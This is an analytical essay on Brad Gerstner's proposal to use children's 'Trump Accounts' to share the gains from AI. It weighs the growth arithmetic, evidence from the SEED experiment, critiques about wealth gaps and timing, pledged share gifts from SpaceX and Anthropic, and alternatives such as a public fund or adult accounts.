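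Technology companies had another reason to stop hiring, and Gerstner had urged one of them to do it. In October 2022, the month before ChatGPT appeared, he wrote an open letter to Meta, in which Altimeter owned millions of shares. He argued that the company had become bloated and lost focus, and that it should cut its staff and its spending on the metaverse, its virtual-reality project. Meta laid off more than 11,000 people soon afterwards, Mollman reported. The episode reflects Gerstner's liking for lean companies, and the layoffs are not evidence that AI was taking jobs.

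They do make the later figures harder to interpret. A company that hired too many people during the pandemic would stop recruiting graduates afterwards even without ChatGPT. On BG2, Gerstner said there was "a lot of truth" in this explanation for the flat staffing at big technology companies. But it can't fully explain what has happened to young workers, because the Stanford gap remains when the technology industry is excluded.

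### Altman and Amodei soften their warnings

The heads of the two labs that Gerstner has backed have also become less gloomy. In June 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that many jobs would go away, though he thought people would find new things to do. In March 2026, he acknowledged that AI was upsetting the balance between labour and capital, according to *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026). By May, he was saying he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic impact because he had expected it to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then, though he added that it still might.

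Altman's retreat is mostly about speed. He also cited his own experience of letting AI answer his messages, then going back to answering them himself because he cares about dealing with people. That is thin evidence about the labour market, since a chief executive's messages are not typical office work. He has also said that the companies using AI most aggressively are often adding staff, according to Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Softens AI Warning, Says Companies Using AI Are Hiring More*. This has the same weakness as the Ramp study, because such companies may have been growing anyway. Three months after Altman said he had been wrong, the Stanford researchers reported that the gap for young workers had widened.

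Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. According to Rogelberg, he said in May 2026 that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, people will do the remaining 10 percent, which will grow to fill their time and make them ten times as productive. Both labs were then preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of about $1 trillion, so they had reason not to frighten voters and politicians. But the earlier warnings also suited the labs, since they implied that AI would soon be able to do much valuable work.

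Gerstner had less to take back because he never said what share of jobs would disappear or when. He was also predicting net job gains about seven months before Altman said he had been wrong. Gerstner's vaguer forecast of slow hiring has held up better than the labs' warnings of rapid losses, partly because it is harder to disprove.

Amodei's new argument also depends on the condition that separates Gerstner from Huang. If workers become ten times as productive, an employer needs the same number of them only if it wants ten times as much work done. A company whose work grows 20 percent a year would take more than 12 years to need that much.

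## Whether Trump Accounts can share the gains from AI

If companies' sales grow faster than their staff, as Gerstner expects, more of what they earn will probably go to shareholders and less to employees. He wants to make everyone a shareholder so that people who lose work share in the gains. In 2023 he also hoped that children would learn how investing works by watching an account grow, Mollman reported.

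### The case for ownership from birth

Gerstner made a fuller case in May 2026, on a panel with Senator Ted Cruz, who wrote the Senate's version of the bill, and the White House economist Kevin Hassett. In the transcript, Milken Institute's *Investing in Economic Mobility*, he said that "the answer to more socialism, is more capitalism". He opposes the campaign for a wealth tax in California and sees it as part of the backlash that the accounts should prevent. He thinks AI makes the backlash more likely because it makes parents anxious about their children's future. He imagined parents who had never owned a share opening the app, finding that their child owned a little of Nvidia and Microsoft, thinking "My kid has a shot", and then adding $10 or $20 of their own.

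The argument has strengths. Nobody has to predict which jobs will be lost, because the shares gain value if AI makes companies more profitable. The child legally owns the money, so a later Congress would find it hard to take back. And now that nearly every child has an account, an employer, a charity or a local restaurant can pay into it.

Gerstner hopes to build on this. In Australia, 12 percent of a worker's pay goes into an investment account that the worker owns. He expects that in 20 years, young Americans will ask to put their Social Security contributions into their Trump Accounts instead. But people who lose their jobs to AI would stop making these contributions, so the change would help them least.

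He also overstates how many people own nothing. He spoke of 70 percent of Americans being left out of the gains from capital, but Gallup found in April that 58 percent of adults own stock, according to *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout*, by the technology investor Sarah Cannon (2026). If a backlash is coming even though most adults own shares, owning a few is not enough to prevent it, and the size of the stake matters too.

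### What $1,000 can grow into

Gerstner has said that an account could reach $50,000 with the federal seed, a match and savings of $10 a week. The table shows the balance after 18 years if shares return 8 percent a year, and the annual return needed to reach $50,000. It ignores tax and inflation.

| Money paid in | Balance at 8 percent | Return needed for $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 seed only | $4,000 | 24 percent |
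| Seed, a single $1,000 match, $10 a week | $28,000 | 13 percent |
| Seed, $10 a week, and a match of $10 a week | $44,000 | 9 percent |
| Seed and $5,000 a year | $198,000 | None, since the deposits total $91,000 |

American shares have returned about 10 percent a year over the long run. Gerstner's $50,000 is therefore reasonable if someone matches the family's savings every week for 18 years, but optimistic if the match comes only once. Cruz told the panel that a child whose family contributed regularly would have $170,000 at 18. At a 7 percent annual return, that would take contributions of about $5,000 a year, the most a family may add.

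Few families are saving at close to these rates. Friends and family added about $1 billion to the accounts between July 4 and the end of November. If each of the 70 million children had received $10 a week, the total would have been about $15 billion.

The $4,000 is the more relevant figure for most children, and it applies only to those who get the seed. With inflation of 2.5 percent, it would buy what about $2,600 buys today. Most of it would come from ordinary market growth, not from AI. If AI raised returns from 8 to 12 percent a year for all 18 years, which would be an extraordinary boom, the $1,000 would grow to $7,700. The child's share of the gains from AI would be the extra $3,700, which is less than a month's pay for someone earning $50,000 a year.

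### The comparison with a basic income

According to machine-written summaries of two podcasts, TBPN in May 2025 and All-In in March 2026, Gerstner called Trump Accounts a capitalist alternative to universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment from the government to everyone. The wording may not be his, but the idea fits what he said at the Milken Institute.

A UBI of $1,000 a month for 270 million adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, while $1,000 for each newborn costs $3.7 billion. The accounts cost far less because they provide almost no income. By a common rule of thumb, a retiree can spend about 4 percent of their savings each year without running out, which comes to $160 on savings of $4,000.

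In today's money, an 18-year-old would need about $300,000 to draw $1,000 a month. At 8 percent returns and 2.5 percent inflation, the government would have to deposit about $117,000 at birth, or some $430 billion a year for all newborns. That would cost far less than a UBI, so replacing a basic income with capital is not absurd. But the deposit would be more than 100 times the current one, and nobody would receive anything for 18 years.

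### Whether accounts change children's lives

Gerstner thinks the accounts do more than build wealth. He told the panel that "we know from controlled studies" that people who start life with savings are more likely to graduate from high school and college, buy a home and start a business, and less likely to go to prison.

The closest test is SEED for Oklahoma Kids, a randomised experiment by researchers at Washington University in St. Louis. They enrolled about 2,700 children born in Oklahoma in 2007 and chose half at random to receive a college savings account with $1,000. At about age four, the children with accounts did somewhat better on a measure of social and emotional development, especially in poorer families. Their mothers had higher hopes for their education and fewer symptoms of depression.

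These results are encouraging for such a small sum, but they are not the ones Gerstner described. The children reached the usual age for finishing high school only in 2025 or 2026, so it is too early to tell from the experiment whether an account helps anyone finish college, let alone buy a home. Studies that only compare children with and without savings are much weaker evidence, because families that save also tend to have more money and education.

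The experiment also casts doubt on his claim that families who make a first deposit go on to make many more. Most of the Oklahoma families that received an account never added money of their own. But they had only been given money, whereas Gerstner wants parents to make a deposit themselves. He has promised $20 each to the first 2.5 million families that add $20, a total of $50 million. The Treasury could find out whether one deposit leads to others by tracking what those families do next.

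### Richer families can add more

The economist Darrick Hamilton (2026), in *New School economist*, argues that the accounts may widen the wealth gap, because what families add will matter more than the seed deposit. His team studied 15 years of survey data on 529 plans, which are tax-favoured college savings accounts. Fewer than 1 percent of lower-income families with young children had one, compared with nearly 30 percent of the highest-income families. The richest tenth held more than three quarters of the money. Hamilton also warns that even a modest balance could push a poor family over the asset limits for food assistance or Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes.

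The table above supports his arithmetic. A child whose parents contribute the maximum would have about 50 times as much as a child with only the seed deposit.

The comparison with 529 plans is inexact, however. Parents had to open those plans themselves, while the government has opened a Trump Account for nearly every child. Rich parents also have less reason to use the new accounts, since growth in a 529 plan is tax-free if the child spends it on education, while growth in a Trump Account is taxable. Many of them will fund the accounts with money they would have saved for their children elsewhere, so the accounts won't widen the gap by their full balance.

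Donors can also favour poorer children, as Gerstner's side points out, but their criteria are sometimes loose. The Dells' gift goes to children in postcodes where the median income is below $150,000, which covers most of the country.

Hamilton prefers baby bonds, with larger public deposits for children from families with less wealth. At an 8 percent annual return, a deposit of $12,500 at birth would reach Gerstner's $50,000 without any family contributions. Giving that deposit to the poorest quarter of newborns would cost about $11.6 billion a year, roughly three times the cost of giving $1,000 to every newborn. Baby bonds are the more direct way to give a stake to people who would otherwise have none. But Gerstner's version benefits every family, which may make it harder for a later Congress to abolish.

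### Whether the accounts own the AI companies

At the Milken Institute, Gerstner said that Americans would share in the growth of SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic. The default fund tracks the S&P 500, which excludes private companies and doesn't immediately admit newly listed ones. S&P Global, which runs the index, refused to loosen its entry requirements for SpaceX, according to Reuters' *SpaceX denied fast index entry by S&P 500* (2026). They include a year of trading and a record of profits. Anthropic listed in November 2026, so it can't join before November 2027.

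By then, private investors such as Altimeter will already have made the gains from Anthropic's rise to $900 billion, and the children will buy in at the market price. They do own a little of the labs indirectly, because the fund holds Microsoft, which has a stake in OpenAI, and Google and Amazon, which have stakes in Anthropic. The fund also holds Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly every AI company. Through these holdings, it captures much of the AI boom.

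Gifts of shares would help to fill this gap. In July 2026, Gerstner proposed that AI companies voluntarily give shares to citizens' accounts, which at the time could hold only index funds. In September, the Treasury and the IRS issued temporary regulations that allowed the accounts to accept donated stock.

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, has come closest to doing what he proposed. On November 25, SpaceX (2026) pledged one new share to every "currently active" Trump Account, and Elon Musk promised to match it from his own holdings. Two shares were then worth about $255, or nearly $18 billion for 70 million children, according to Lin (2026), in *Elon Musk vows a SpaceX share for 'all kids in America'*. Musk said that the company would transfer its shares in December and that he would give his in June 2027, when he is free to do so. At the start of December, no shares had been transferred,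 and SpaceX listed government approvals among the risks.

The total could be much smaller. SpaceX has not said whether accounts that no parent has claimed count as active. If only the roughly 10 million accounts parents had opened by October qualify, the gift is worth about $2.5 billion.

SpaceX spends no cash to issue the new shares, but Lin calculates that they reduce everyone else's ownership by about 0.5 percent. Musk owns roughly 45 percent of the company, so he bears nearly half of that dilution, though he will still control about 82 percent of the votes. Accounts that were empty would hold shares in only one company, and families generally couldn't sell them for five years, or until the childhood rules stop applying if that comes sooner. That is much riskier than the index fund Gerstner campaigned for.

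Musk has also said that he will give every child another share each year. At the November price, eight shares would be worth more than the government's $1,000. Giving away 70 million shares a year would take about 1 percent of his current holding annually, so he could afford it, but he has not explained how it would work.

In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), published in October, Anthropic instead committed 5 percent of its shares to a fund that it wholly owns, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. The fund might give to charities or make "direct distributions to specific populations", and the company names workers hurt by AI as one concern. At the $900 billion valuation, 5 percent is $45 billion, or about $640 for each child with a Trump Account. But Anthropic did not respond when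 asked whether Americans would get the shares directly, according to *Anthropic silent on whether it will distribute shares to Americans* (Sorace, Nitzberg and Kazin, 2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that one of Anthropic's seven founders also plans a large personal gift to the accounts. He did not name the founder or say how much the gift would be, according to EconoTimes' *Bessent Says Anthropic Founder Plans Large Trump Accounts Donation* (2026).

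### A public fund instead

In July, Gerstner objected to the government holding AI companies' shares in a fund. He had made a similar complaint about Social Security in May, saying that workers pay into a government programme and own nothing in it.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants such a fund. His bill would give the government half of the AI companies, according to Ma (2026) in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*. Sanders argues that the public would share the financial gains and that the government could block company decisions that might harm Americans. Trump Accounts don't offer that kind of control, since a child with two SpaceX shares has no real say in what SpaceX does.

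If Anthropic is valued at $900 billion, half of it alone would be worth about $1,300 for every American. But fast-growing companies seldom pay dividends, so the fund could pay people little at first unless it sold shares. Investors would also pay less for a company if they expected the government to take half, and some would stop funding new ones.

David Sacks, who was the Trump administration's AI adviser, said he could "almost support" the bill as a "stupidity tax" on AI executives who had frightened the public about jobs. He opposes it because he thinks a government that owns AI companies could use them to rewrite history, watch citizens and enforce approved behaviour. Non-voting shares would address part of this objection, but the government would still profit from companies it is supposed to regulate.

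President Trump has been friendlier to the idea. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, reports that in June he spoke of making the public "a partnership in this revolution". Ma cites a report that officials had discussed with AI executives, including Sam Altman, whether companies might voluntarily give shares to the government, which could then pay dividends to households. Companies would choose whether to give, as Gerstner wants, but the government would hold the shares.

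For decades, Alaska has run a public fund that invests part of the state's oil wealth and pays nearly every resident, including children, a yearly dividend. So a government fund can get cash to people of all ages, which the children's accounts can't. But Alaskan politicians have fought for years over the size of the dividend, a problem that people who own their accounts outright don't have.

Gerstner has money at stake in this choice. The Sanders bill could cost Altimeter a lot because the firm owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. A voluntary gift of a few percent would cost it much less and might help prevent the bill from passing.

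### Children born after 2028

A child born in January 2029 will be eligible for an account but won't get the $1,000 deposit unless Congress extends it. An extension would cost very little relative to a federal budget of trillions of dollars.

Gerstner also counts on private money. In May he predicted hundreds of billions of dollars in gifts within 12 months. *Corporate America backs Trump Accounts* (Bennett, 2026) reports that by July his forecast was more than $100 billion in the same period. The SpaceX and Musk pledge, the largest so far, comes to $18 billion at most. Even if Gerstner is right, gifts to today's children won't help those born later, and donors can stop giving at any time.

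### Adults who lose work now

The accounts' greatest weakness as an answer to AI is their timing. A child born in 2026 can't withdraw anything until January 2044. The workers aged 22 to 25 whose jobs the Stanford researchers studied are too old to have an account, and a parent who loses a job can't withdraw money from their child's account. Today's 17-year-olds, who will soon be looking for work, were born too early for the federal deposit and are too old for the Dells' gift, which stops at age 10.

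The accounts make more sense if displacement is slow and lasts for decades, as Gerstner's talk of reduced hiring suggests. People starting work in the 2040s would then have some capital when they needed it. But the adults who bear the early losses would get nothing from the accounts.

Gerstner has said "we have to raise the floor for everybody", and he praised the new Trump IRAs, retirement accounts for adults. Hassett told the panel that savers with incomes below $30,000 would get a federal match and that he hoped to raise the limit. A match helps people who can afford to save, and money in a retirement account is little use to someone who needs to pay the rent.

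Cannon proposes "Innovation Accounts" for adults, which would hold a fund of technology shares and let people cash out gains every couple of years. Putting $1,000 in an account for every adult would cost about $270 billion, or $190 billion excluding households with more than $500,000 of wealth. She suggests starting with a $5 billion pilot that would give a million people $5,000 each, paid for by the founders and investors who have done well from AI.

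Her projections rely on an exceptional decade in which the Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by technology companies, returned 21 percent a year. At that rate, $5,000 would have gained more than $28,000. At 8 percent, it would gain about $5,800 over ten years, and around $400 in a typical early year. A worker who could withdraw only gains would have only that $400 to live on that year. Cannon accepts that the accounts would not replace a lost job, but thinks they could help someone retrain or start a business.

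She also suggests limiting the accounts to workers in industries where unemployment has risen to one and a half times its ten-year average. This would direct money to people who have been laid off, which neither Trump Accounts nor Trump IRAs do. But it could miss graduates looking for their first job, because official statistics assign unemployed people to the industry of their last job.
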